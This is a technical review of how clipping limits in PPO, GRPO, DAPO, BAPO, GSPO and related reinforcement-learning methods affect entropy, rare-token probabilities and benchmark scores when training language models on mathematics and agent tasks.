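| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91% | 84% | 66% | 50% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 92% | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| AIME 2024 | 86% | 79% | 76% | 64% |
| AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | 90% | 83% | 76% | 64% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 85% | 76% | 82% | 70% |

The 99% columns are more relevant to the proof because, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its bound requires the dominant token to have at least about 98.6% of the probability. The proof also covers only one update on one sampled token, in the usual case where that token is the dominant one.

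The remaining contexts matter more than their number suggests, because Qi and colleagues found that clipping tended to act where entropy was high, and a dominant token is least likely there. The signs can still be right in these contexts. If ten tokens share nearly all the probability equally, e^(−H) is about 0.1, and any token well below that is surprising enough for the signs to hold. But a moderately probable token can also cross a limit in these contexts, and clipping it could have the opposite effect.

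### Runs with random rewards

In training runs with random rewards and symmetric clipping, entropy fell in small instruction-tuned models from three families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. The clipping limits were 0.8 and 1.2 for Qwen and Llama, and 0.9 and 1.1 for OLMo 2, which learned slowly. Entropy in the Qwen model also fell when the chance of a reward was 30% or 70% instead of 50%, and when the rewards came from a normal distribution. A small KL penalty did not remove the opposing effects of the two limits.

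In these runs, the upper limit has the stronger effect when both limits use the same ε. Park and colleagues do not explain the imbalance, but it may arise because the formula weights tokens by their current probability, which has risen for tokens above the upper limit and fallen for those below the lower limit. In the four-token example, weighting by the old probabilities would reverse the result, with +0.078 from the lower limit and −0.068 from the upper one.

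The other possible reason is that the upper limit is closer to the starting ratio of 1 on a log scale. The log-ratio must rise by 0.18 for the ratio to reach 1.2, but fall by 0.22 for it to reach 0.8. If log-ratios drift equally fast in both directions, more tokens will cross the upper limit. Training with limits of 0.833 and 1.2, which are equally far from 1 on a log scale, would show how much this matters.

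Park and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether the two effects also occur in a real network. The theory assumes each probability can be adjusted independently, whereas real training changes shared weights with an adaptive optimiser, usually AdamW. They took nine checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model from three training runs, one with both limits and two with one limit removed. They combined each checkpoint with two stored batches of rollouts, giving 18 starting points with 1,152 responses and 396,687 tokens in total.

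From each starting point they made one update, on which clipping has no effect. They then copied the complete state of the model and optimiser four times and made a second update from each copy, with no limits, the lower limit only, the upper limit only, or both. On average, adding the lower limit raised entropy whether or not the upper limit was present. Adding the upper limit lowered entropy with or without the lower limit.

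This comparison is the strongest evidence for the direction of the two effects, because the four copies differed only in their clipping. But it measures a single update, so it cannot show how the effects add up over a long run. The training runs provide evidence of that, but they are less controlled because two runs soon generate different rollouts.

### What happens to entropy without clipping?

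Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the same contrast in a larger model. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on random rewards, entropy fell steadily with symmetric clipping and rose without it.

The first-order effects of random updates cancel out on average. Chen and colleagues traced the rise in entropy to a smaller effect that grows with the square of the step size and depends on how uneven the policy is. They calculated that, with two options, random updates lower entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824, and raise it otherwise.

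For example, if two options have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, their logits differ by about 4.6. Narrowing that gap by 1 raises entropy by about 0.07, but widening it by 1 lowers entropy by only about 0.03, so equal changes in both directions raise entropy on average. The upper limit weakens this effect by restricting the larger increases in the rare option's probability.

### The dispute over random rewards and test scores

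Random rewards have sometimes raised scores on mathematics tests by a large amount, although a more predictable model isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using a coin toss to decide the reward for each response. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when the model was trained on correct rewards. Even if most of the rewarded answers were right, that alone could not explain the gain, because most of the penalised answers would be right too.

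Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote Python code in its answers, although it couldn't run it. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without code. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy within each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half the gain.

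Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping caused the shift by favouring what the model already tended to do. To test this, they switched clipping off in the code in one run, and in two others they removed its effect by changing the batch sizes so that each round of sampling had only one update. Over 650 steps, only the run with clipping showed both more code and a lasting gain. However, repeated runs without clipping varied widely, and some reached high scores by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the original version of the paper, but in their February 2026 revision they name clipping bias as the explanation.

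Oertell, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison with other algorithms. Under random rewards, two methods that follow the true gradient more closely barely changed performance, while GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. The researchers also built a problem with two actions that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, but the simplest policy-gradient method did not. The drift can therefore occur without a language model or memorised answers. This doesn't show that clipping alone causes it, because GRPO also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation.

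Chen and colleagues argue that clipping did not cause the gains. They trained the same model several times with and without clipping, using Shao's settings. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper limit.

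The runs show that clipping is not necessary for a gain. Together with Shao's variable runs, they also suggest that a handful of seeds is too few to measure its effect on accuracy. The calculation is less decisive because it compares the typical sizes of the two terms and ignores their directions. Under random rewards, the larger term changes direction at each step and mostly cancels out, while the smaller one consistently pushes towards the same tokens. A steady drift would add up to more than random steps 17 times its size after about 290 steps, and Shao's runs lasted 300 steps or more. Chen's own entropy curves show that clipping a tiny share of tokens can change a model systematically.

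Their alternative explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models because more of their answers are already right. In a group of G rollouts with n right answers, they define the damage as the advantage that correct rewards would have given the right answers, minus the advantage those answers actually received. The expected damage is n(G − n)/G. For 16 rollouts, it is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right.

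This explains the steadier curves of stronger models well, but it doesn't explain an average gain. Random rewards give the right answers an expected advantage of zero, so the expected damage equals all the useful signal that correct rewards would have provided. For a model with 14 right answers, the damage is small because correct rewards would have provided little signal. The formula also gives the same damage for 2 right answers as for 14.

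Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen family. Without clipping, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. With clipping, it also improved and did not collapse. They take this as evidence that the gains do not depend on the test questions having been in the Qwen models' training data. But they also report signs that MATH-500 was in the training data of both the original Llama model and its teacher, so this experiment cannot rule out memorisation.

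### Same data, different gains

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on both points in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model cannot have memorised. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved to more selected data. Each checkpoint generated a fixed set of rollouts. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, using identical random rewards, and ran every combination of checkpoint and rollout set 16 times, with 500 updates per run.

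| Source of rollouts | Learner | Accuracy at start | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| earlier checkpoint | earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| earlier checkpoint | later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| later checkpoint | earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| later checkpoint | later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each pair, the same right and wrong answers received the same rewards, yet the later checkpoint gained more. The number of right answers in the training data therefore cannot fully explain the gains, contrary to Chen's account. The rollouts also mattered, since both learners gained more on average from the later checkpoint's responses. The experiment did not vary clipping, so clipping could still have played a role. The two learners assign different probabilities to the same text, so the same clipping limits could affect different tokens in each.

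Random rewards are an unreliable way to improve a model, even one that can respond well to them. In ordinary training, where the later checkpoint generated its own rollouts, its mean gain over eight runs was 26.8 points, but four runs produced most of it. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the mean gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three.

Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one checkpoint's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. With random tokens alone, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Training can therefore raise scores without valid questions, provided the prompt still makes the model respond as it does to mathematics problems.

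This fits another of Shao's findings, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15 points with no training when its answers had to begin with a sentence proposing to use Python. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat better prompting before anyone claims it improved reasoning. By that standard, only about 6 of the 21.4 points gained from random rewards remain.

A drift towards existing habits can help or hurt, depending on the habit. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but was right 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. Making that model more predictable in the same way would make its more accurate method, answering without code, even rarer.

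## What changes when the upper limit is looser than the lower one?

If the upper limit holds down the probability of rare tokens and lowers entropy, the simplest remedy is to raise it. *DAPO* (2025), a report by ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong on training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, calls this change clip-higher. It keeps the lower limit at 0.8 (ε_low = 0.2) and raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 (ε_high = 0.28).

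In the team's first runs with PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. The team blamed the upper limit, which restrains unlikely tokens but lets likely ones approach a probability of 1. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

The team left the lower limit unchanged, arguing that loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero and so shrink the range of responses the model samples.

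### Which tokens gain room

The table gives the highest probability a token can reach in one round of sampling before the clip removes its upward push.

| Old probability | Upper limit 1.2 | Upper limit 1.28 | Extra room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.128 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | no limit | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | no limit | no limit | none |

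Clip-higher allows the same maximum relative increase for every token with a probability below 0.78, so moderately probable tokens can gain far more probability in absolute terms than rare ones. Rare tokens benefit mainly because they hit the old limit most often. The benefit also compounds over rounds. If the limit held exactly and a token hit it every round, its probability would take 16 rounds to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 22 under symmetric clipping. Starting from 0.0001, it would take 35 rounds, compared with 47.

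Raising the upper limit also turns a small bias against growth into a small bias towards it. Suppose a rare token's probability rises to its upper limit in one round and falls to its lower limit in the next. Under symmetric clipping, it ends at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times its original value. With clip-higher, it ends at 1.28 × 0.8 = 1.024 times that value. An upper limit of 1.25 would make the two moves cancel exactly.

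Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related bound on entropy. If every token's ratio in a given context stays within the limits, the entropy in that context cannot fall below 1 − ε_low times its old value or rise above 1 + ε_high times it. Clip-higher therefore permits entropy to rise by up to 28% or fall by up to 20% per round. But ratios often go outside the limits in practice, and allowing larger increases does not mean that they will occur.

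### The original ablation

*DAPO* added its techniques one at a time and measured the average accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem in the 2024 AIME.

| Configuration | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + no loss from responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + clip-higher | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for excessive length | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token in the loss | 42% |
| + no prompts whose rollouts are all right or all wrong | 50% |

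Clip-higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points gained, or about 0.6 of a problem on a 30-problem exam. The 32 attempts reduce the noise from sampling answers, but they don't show how much the result would vary if the team repeated the training. Clip-higher might also have added more or less if the team had introduced it first or last. The system made 16 gradient updates after each round of sampling, so clip-higher had many chances to take effect.

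Clip-higher has a clearer effect on entropy. In a comparison of training with and without it, clip-higher kept entropy from collapsing and made the samples more diverse. But more entropy is not always a good sign. Before the team gave every token equal weight, each token in a long response had too little influence, so training failed to discourage gibberish and repetition in those responses. Entropy and length then both rose in a way the team describes as unhealthy.

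### Removing one limit completely

Park and colleagues compared the two limits more directly by removing each in turn. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mathematics problems released with *DAPO*, with 16 updates per round of sampling, and ran each configuration three times. Within each run they averaged the scores at steps 190, 200 and 210. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the three runs, with the averages taken over four mathematics benchmarks.

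| Clipping | Average pass@32 | Average mean@32 | AIME 2024 pass@32 | AIME 2024 mean@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| symmetric, 0.8 and 1.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 26.3 ± 4.4 | 14.3 ± 1.3 |
| no upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 38.2 ± 2.5 | 14.6 ± 1.5 |
| no lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 24.9 ± 7.0 | 12.6 ± 1.4 |

Without the upper limit, the model solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32), but its average attempt was no better. On the 2024 AIME, its pass@32 was 12 points higher, or between three and four problems. The correct answers were therefore spread over more problems. This doesn't establish whether they came from new strategies.

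Three runs give only moderate confidence in the overall result. The 5-point gain in average pass@32 is about 2.3 times its standard error if the runs are treated as independent. The 3.3-point loss from removing the lower limit is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Removing the upper limit also made results on MATH-500 vary more. Pass@32 was 88.3 ± 1.2 with symmetric clipping and 85.7 ± 11.3 without the upper limit. A spread that wide means at least one run did clearly worse than the runs with symmetric clipping. Removing the lower limit gave 80.0 ± 14.4, a similar spread.

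In the learning curves, pass@32 tended to decline during training, and removing the upper limit slowed the decline. At least part of the advantage at step 200 is therefore ability that the model would have lost under symmetric clipping. Park and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics.

Another experiment tested milder settings on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, combining three upper limits (1.2, 1.25 and 1.3) with five lower limits (0.7, 0.75, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9). Across the 15 combinations, higher entropy went with higher pass@32 on all four measures of correlation. Mean@32 showed no clear upward or downward trend with entropy.

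This grid is weaker evidence than the experiment with repeated runs. It covers one small model on GSM8K, and changing the limits alters how fast the model learns as well as its entropy. With a lower limit of 0.9, entropy exploded at every upper limit, while with 0.85 it did not explode at any of them. In this range, tightening the lower limit by 0.05 affected stability more than raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.3. A developer who wants the upper limit to be the looser one can either raise it or tighten the lower limit, but tightening the lower limit even slightly too far can make entropy explode.

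### Lifting the limits for rare tokens only

The experiments described so far changed the limits for all tokens. Qi and colleagues started from clip-higher and removed the limits only for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. They also tested removing the upper and lower limits separately.

Removing the upper limit for these rare tokens kept entropy high but did not significantly speed up learning. Removing the lower limit made the model learn much faster at first, but then entropy collapsed and the training reward dropped. Removing both limits gave fast learning without the collapse.

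The faster learning here came from suppressing rare tokens in bad responses, which complicates the usual argument for clip-higher, that good rare tokens need room to become more probable. Qi and colleagues compare this result with earlier research on preference training, where making bad responses less likely also sped up learning. The later collapse supports the warning in *DAPO* about loosening the lower limit, at least when nothing offsets it. Freeing rare tokens in both directions seems to have provided that offset, because their probability could rise in good responses as quickly as it fell in bad ones.

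The upper limit had a weak effect in this experiment, but the baseline had already set it at 1.28, so the experiment measured the benefit of loosening it further, not the benefit of clip-higher itself. The experiment also reported training reward, which resembles mean@k more than pass@k. Park and colleagues also found no gain in mean@32 from removing the upper limit, so the two experiments agree more than their main conclusions suggest.

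### Why a looser lower limit hurt in another set-up

In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Raising the upper limit improved performance and counteracted the fall in entropy, though entropy then climbed rapidly. Loosening the lower limit worsened performance early on and made entropy collapse sooner.

Both groups saw entropy collapse after loosening only the lower limit. They disagree about whether learning speeds up before the collapse, possibly because their experiments differed in several ways.

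One difference is that Qi and colleagues freed only tokens with a probability below 0.1 from the limit, and these cannot lose more than 0.1. Xi and colleagues loosened the limit for all tokens, so a token at 0.9 in a bad response could fall further than before. A separate experiment by Qi and colleagues suggests that large falls like this are what make training unstable. They started with an unstable method that had no clipping, and blocked only updates on tokens in bad responses whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These were at most 0.5% of updates, yet blocking them stabilised training. With a threshold of 0.8, training was still unstable.

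The rollouts also differed in age. Xi and colleagues studied training on stale data, which systems produce when they reuse a batch many times or pause a long response and finish it with a later version of the model. As the data became older, entropy fell faster and more tokens hit the limits, so loosening a limit has more effect on older data.

The balance between good and bad responses may also have differed. In Xi and colleagues' runs, tokens with negative advantages outnumbered the rest and contributed more to the loss. The model often failed early in training, and it wrote longer responses to difficult questions, so its failures contained more tokens. Updates were already dominated by tokens whose probabilities were being pushed down, and loosening the lower limit added more of them. The other experiment also had some protection against falling entropy, because its upper limit was already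 1.28.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The restriction to rare tokens seems the most likely explanation, because it rules out the large falls that Qi and colleagues identified as the source of instability.

### One setting, several outcomes

The same modest increase in the upper limit has prevented collapse in some runs, only delayed it in others, and raised entropy too far in still others. In all five of Qi and colleagues' larger experiments, limits of 0.8 and 1.27 led to excessively high entropy, while the other methods did not. One of the runs with these limits, on a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, collapsed.

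*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, reports the opposite. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for information over several turns. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps and learning stalled. A small entropy bonus failed to stop the collapse, and a large one produced incoherent text.

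In the fourth version, which used clip-higher, entropy stayed healthy for longer but still collapsed. Verma explains that clip-higher lets the probability of good rare tokens grow faster but doesn't remove the main cause of falling entropy, which is that training keeps rewarding what the model already does well. This agrees with the runs by Park and colleagues in which entropy fell under real rewards even with no upper limit. A short test can therefore be misleading, because a run may look stable for a few hundred steps and collapse later.

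The fifth version kept the upper limit at 1.28 and added a method called Clip-Cov. For each token, Clip-Cov subtracts the average probability from the token's probability and the average advantage from its advantage, then multiplies the two differences. A high product usually means that the token is already likely and the update would make it more likely. Clip-Cov removes a fraction of the tokens with high products from the update, in this case 0.02%. Entropy then oscillated and declined slowly, from about 0.73 to about 0.64 by step 750.

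This account is a useful report of what can happen, but it is weak evidence about causes. Verma gives no entropy figures for the clip-higher run, and the versions were successive attempts, not a controlled comparison.

Numerical precision may be one reason the same limits behave differently in different systems. Petrenko and colleagues point out that common training software rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, before it computes the ratio. The format is coarser for numbers further from zero, such as the log-probabilities of rare tokens. Neighbouring values are about 0.0005 apart for a token with probability 0.9, but about 0.03 apart for a token with probability 0.01, so rounding can change the rarer token's ratio by about 3% in either direction.

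Petrenko and colleagues proved that this rounding raises the computed ratio on average. In their experiments, more tokens hit the upper limit and fewer hit the lower one than at full precision, which is the opposite of clip-higher's effect. The average bias looks too small to explain this alone, since the spacing of the numbers implies a rise of only about 0.01% for a token with probability 0.01. The measured shift still matters, and keeping the model's outputs in full precision removes it.

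### Limits that move during training

If no fixed pair of limits suits every run, the training software can adjust them during training. BAPO (balanced policy optimisation), a method from Xi and colleagues, sets new limits before each update. The goal is for tokens with positive advantages to contribute at least a target share of the loss, which the researchers set at 0.4.

BAPO starts with a lower limit of 0.6, which is looser than in symmetric clipping, and an upper limit of 1.2. It changes these limits only if too small a share of the update comes from good responses. It then raises the upper limit in steps of 0.05, which admits more tokens from good responses, and the lower limit in steps of 0.02, which excludes more tokens from bad ones. It stops when the share reaches the target or the limits reach their maximum values, 0.9 for the lower and 3.0 for the upper.

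The table compares BAPO with GRPO on models that Xi and colleagues had first trained on worked solutions. Each score is an average over 16 attempts.

| Model | Exam | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 66.9% | 69.2% | 70.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | AIME 2025 | 59.0% | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 84.4% | 84.6% | 87.1% |
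| 32 billion parameters | AIME 2025 | 78.1% | 78.8% | 80.0% |

BAPO scores higher in every row, but by 1.2 to 3.3 points, which is at most one problem. The gain was larger for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which scored 66.0% on the MATH benchmark with BAPO and 58.4% with GRPO. These comparisons don't show whether adjusting the limits is better than simply raising the upper one, as clip-higher does. Xi and colleagues tested this on the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using rollouts of different ages, and BAPO did better than clip-higher at each age.

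BAPO controls entropy only indirectly, through the balance between upward and downward pushes. Petrenko and colleagues propose ADAPO, which directly targets a chosen entropy level by making the clipping limits asymmetric and adjusting them during training. In principle, this can correct entropy that is too low by loosening the upper limit relative to the lower one, and entropy that is too high by doing the reverse.

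The case for an entropy target rests partly on a correlation across training runs. Petrenko and colleagues found that test accuracy was higher in runs that kept more entropy throughout training. If two runs had similar entropy until the last few steps, a difference at the end hardly affected accuracy. The correlation may not be causal, since a run that is going badly for another reason might also lose entropy early.

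ADAPO and a companion method, REPO, which changes the advantages instead of the limits, gave the best results among methods that reuse rollouts. They matched training that samples new rollouts for every update, and the resulting models could still learn well when training moved on to a new task. Some of the improvement over earlier systems came from fixing the numerical problems rather than from controlling entropy. Those fixes were enough to set a record at the time on AppWorld, a benchmark for AI agents, with 79% on the normal test set and 71% on the harder one.

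## What happens to a rare token when the whole response is clipped as a unit?

The clipping rules described so far test each token separately. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSPO, a method that Alibaba's Qwen team developed and used to train its Qwen3 models. GSPO computes one ratio per response and clips the response as a whole, so either all the tokens in a response keep their gradient or none do.

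### One ratio per response

For a response of T tokens with token ratios r₁ to r_T, the GSPO ratio is their geometric mean:

s = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T) = exp( (1/T) Σ log r_t ).

The product inside the brackets is the probability of the whole response under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy. Taking the T-th root brings it back to the scale of a single token. GSPO then maximises the average over responses of

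min( sA, clip(s, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)A ),

which is PPO's formula with s in place of r. A response loses its gradient only when s has passed a limit in the direction its advantage favours.

For a response that keeps its gradient, the two methods differ only in how they weight the tokens:

- GRPO: (A/T) Σ r_t ∇log π_t
- GSPO: (A/T) s Σ ∇log π_t

The difference matters most for rare tokens, because their ratios move furthest from 1. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 5 and the others have a ratio of 1, so that s is about 1.0016. If the response scored badly, GRPO lowers that token's probability with five times the ordinary strength, while GSPO lowers it with almost the ordinary strength. If the response scored well and the token's ratio is instead 0.5, GRPO raises its probability with half the ordinary strength, while GSPO raises it with almost full strength.

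Zheng and colleagues argue that optimisation should treat the whole response as a unit because the reward is given to the whole response. Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the policy that generated the samples and the policy being trained by averaging over many reweighted samples, but GRPO samples only one token from each next-token distribution. In their view, its token weights therefore add noise that builds up over long responses. They report training collapses that they could not reverse, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the clipping limits.

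The argument about samples is only partly convincing, since each response is also a single draw from an enormous number of possible responses. Taking the T-th root also means that s is no longer the correct weight. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the full product is an unbiased correction with high variance, and that normalising it reduces the variance but introduces bias. For a 10,000-token response with s = 1.0004, the correct weight is about 55. s is easier to defend as a measure of how far a response has drifted than as a correction for the drift.

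### A budget shared by all the tokens

Taking logarithms turns the upper limit into a budget. The ratio s stays at or below 1 + ε_high exactly when

Σ log r_t ≤ T × ln(1 + ε_high).

Zheng and colleagues set ε_low to 0.0003 and ε_high to 0.0004, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO in the same experiments. The table shows how much one token's probability can change before the response reaches a clipping limit, if the other tokens' probabilities stay the same.

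| Response length | Total rise allowed in log-ratios | One token can rise to | Total fall allowed | One token can fall to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.04 | 1.04 times its old probability | 0.03 | 0.97 times |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.4 | 1.5 times | 0.3 | 0.74 times |
| 10,000 tokens | 4 | 55 times | 3 | 0.05 times |

If only one token's probability changes in a well-scored response of 10,000 tokens, GSPO could let it rise from 0.001 to about 0.055 before the token loses its gradient. In a 100-token response, it could rise only to 0.00104. Symmetric clipping, with an upper limit of 1.2, would allow a rise to 0.0012 at either length. GSPO is looser than this limit in responses longer than about 460 tokens and stricter in shorter ones.

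Token-level clipping lets the probability of the whole response change far more than clipping the response as a unit does. If every token in a 1,000-token response had a ratio of 1.2, the response would be about 10⁷⁹ times as likely as before, without any token passing its limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point with a product of 10⁵⁰.

GSPO limits only the sum of the tokens' log-ratios, so it treats rare tokens the same as common ones while the sum stays within the limit. But rare tokens account for most of the change it allows. A token that starts with a probability of 0.9 can add at most 0.11 to the sum, because its probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a token that starts at 0.01 can add up to 4.6. The same push also changes the rarer token's log-ratio much more.

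A good response that reaches its answer through several unlikely tokens should therefore hit the upper clipping limit sooner than a routine response of the same length. Clipping then stops the response from raising the probability of any of its tokens, including the unlikely ones that made it succeed. This is an inference from the formula, and the GSPO experiments did not test it.

Falls in some tokens' probabilities also offset rises in others. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *CARM* that token ratios of 10 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of exactly 1. In a real example of 8,619 tokens, the absolute values of the log-ratios add up to about 211, but the rises and falls partly cancel, leaving a net change of about 22. A rare token's probability can therefore rise well beyond the figures in the table if other tokens in the response have become less likely.

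### Short and long responses

The limit on a response's summed log-ratio grows in proportion to its length, but the typical size of that sum grows more slowly. Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, measured the sum for 217,454 responses and found a standard deviation of about 0.03 times the square root of the length. With that spread, about 34% of 1,000-token responses would exceed Zheng's upper limit, but only 9% of 10,000-token ones would. In Mao and colleagues' own GSPO runs, the clipped share also fell as responses got longer.

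FSPO makes the clipping budget proportional to the square root of response length. With a factor of 0.03, one token's probability could rise 1.35-fold in a 100-token response, 2.6-fold in a 1,000-token response and 20-fold in a 10,000-token response. In a short answer, a rare token's probability can rise much more than under GSPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, FSPO's best average score on three mathematics benchmarks was 49.8%, compared with 47.0% for GSPO. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 29.2% and 28.2%.

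A second length effect favours short responses. GSPO, like the original GRPO, divides each response's push by its length, so a token in a 10,000-token response gets a tenth of the push it would get in a 1,000-token one. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that clipping makes this worse. When the lower limit is closer to 1 than the upper one, GSPO discards more bad responses than good ones. Good responses then dominate the update, and the short ones get the strongest push per token.

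In a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, response length collapsed under GSPO but not under GRPO. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data made GSPO's responses grow. Liu and colleagues multiply each response's loss by its length, which restores equal weight per token. They also use clipping limits about six times as wide as Zheng's, so the probability of one token in a 1,000-token response could rise 12-fold before the response is clipped.

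### How much GSPO discards, and what does the work

Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO clipped about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did, and changing the clipping limits did not eliminate the difference. *DCPO* (2025) reports that GSPO discards more than 10% of the responses with non-zero advantages.

GSPO still outperformed GRPO with the same compute, both in training and on tests of mathematics and programming, when Zheng's group trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with four updates per round of sampling. *ARLArena* (2026) also identifies sequence-level clipping as a key factor in stable training of multi-turn agents. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. But GSPO changes the weights, the clipping unit and the effective limits together, so we can't tell from their comparison which change helped.

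Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, tested GSPO's clipping rule with and without s as a weight. In both runs they trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics, with clipping limits of 0.9994 and 1.0008. The two learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO's performance comes from the clipping rather than the weight. Yao and colleagues call the result preliminary.

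The overlap is unsurprising, because inside those limits s changes an update by less than 0.1%, and it provides little evidence about whether the full, unnormalised weight would help. The equivalent test of GRPO is more informative, because token ratios vary much more. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model with limits of 0.8 and 1.2, removing the weights made almost no difference, but also removing the clipping made training collapse.

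GSPO's main practical benefit is for mixture-of-experts models. Zheng and colleagues found that after each update, about 10% of the sub-networks their model used for the same response were different, which made token ratios fluctuate sharply. GRPO converged properly only when they recorded the original sub-networks and reused them to compute the ratios. GSPO didn't need this, because the probability of the whole response was much steadier.

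*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* also suggests that GSPO could use the inference engine's probabilities directly, since a response-level ratio should tolerate small numerical differences. However, a large difference on one token can exceed the limit for the whole response. The token in the *LongCat-Next* example has a ratio of 0.025 between the two engines, which is a log-ratio of −3.7, while a 10,000-token response is allowed a total fall of only 3.

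These properties depend on clipping limits of the right size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a sample GSPO configuration with ε = 0.2, which would raise the budget of a 1,000-token response from 0.4 to 182. Verma warns that such limits clip about 0% of responses, leaving the update unrestrained.

### Dropping whole responses

Other systems use a response-level score to decide which responses to train on, and often still apply token-level clipping to the responses they keep. The simplest filter, or mask, multiplies all the token ratios and rejects the response if the product exceeds a threshold. This product can grow or shrink exponentially with response length, so *P1-VL* (2026), a report on a model for physics olympiads, bases its mask on the geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product for a response of T tokens.

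Mao and colleagues tested a fixed limit on the full product, using it as a clipping rule instead of a mask. This rule discarded long responses more often than short ones, the opposite of GSPO's bias. Response length later grew sharply, and much of the added text was filler. They suggest that clipping removed the training signal from long wrong answers, so the model no longer learned to avoid them.

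A mask can also depend on the single token where the two policies differ most. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) drop a whole response if the KL divergence between the policies exceeds a threshold at any position, because the theoretical error bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token. PPO's clip does not control this divergence, and it leaves large ratios uncapped when the advantage is negative. They argue that removing only the token that exceeds the threshold is not enough, because the rest of the response is no longer reliable evidence.

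Since the test compares whole distributions, a rare token's large ratio does not trigger it if little probability has moved. If something else triggers it, the whole response is clipped, including any rare tokens. The theoretical bound on the error remains loose at realistic lengths. In an example with 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001, Li and colleagues lower the bound from 1,677 to 8.2, which is still above the largest possible reward of 1.

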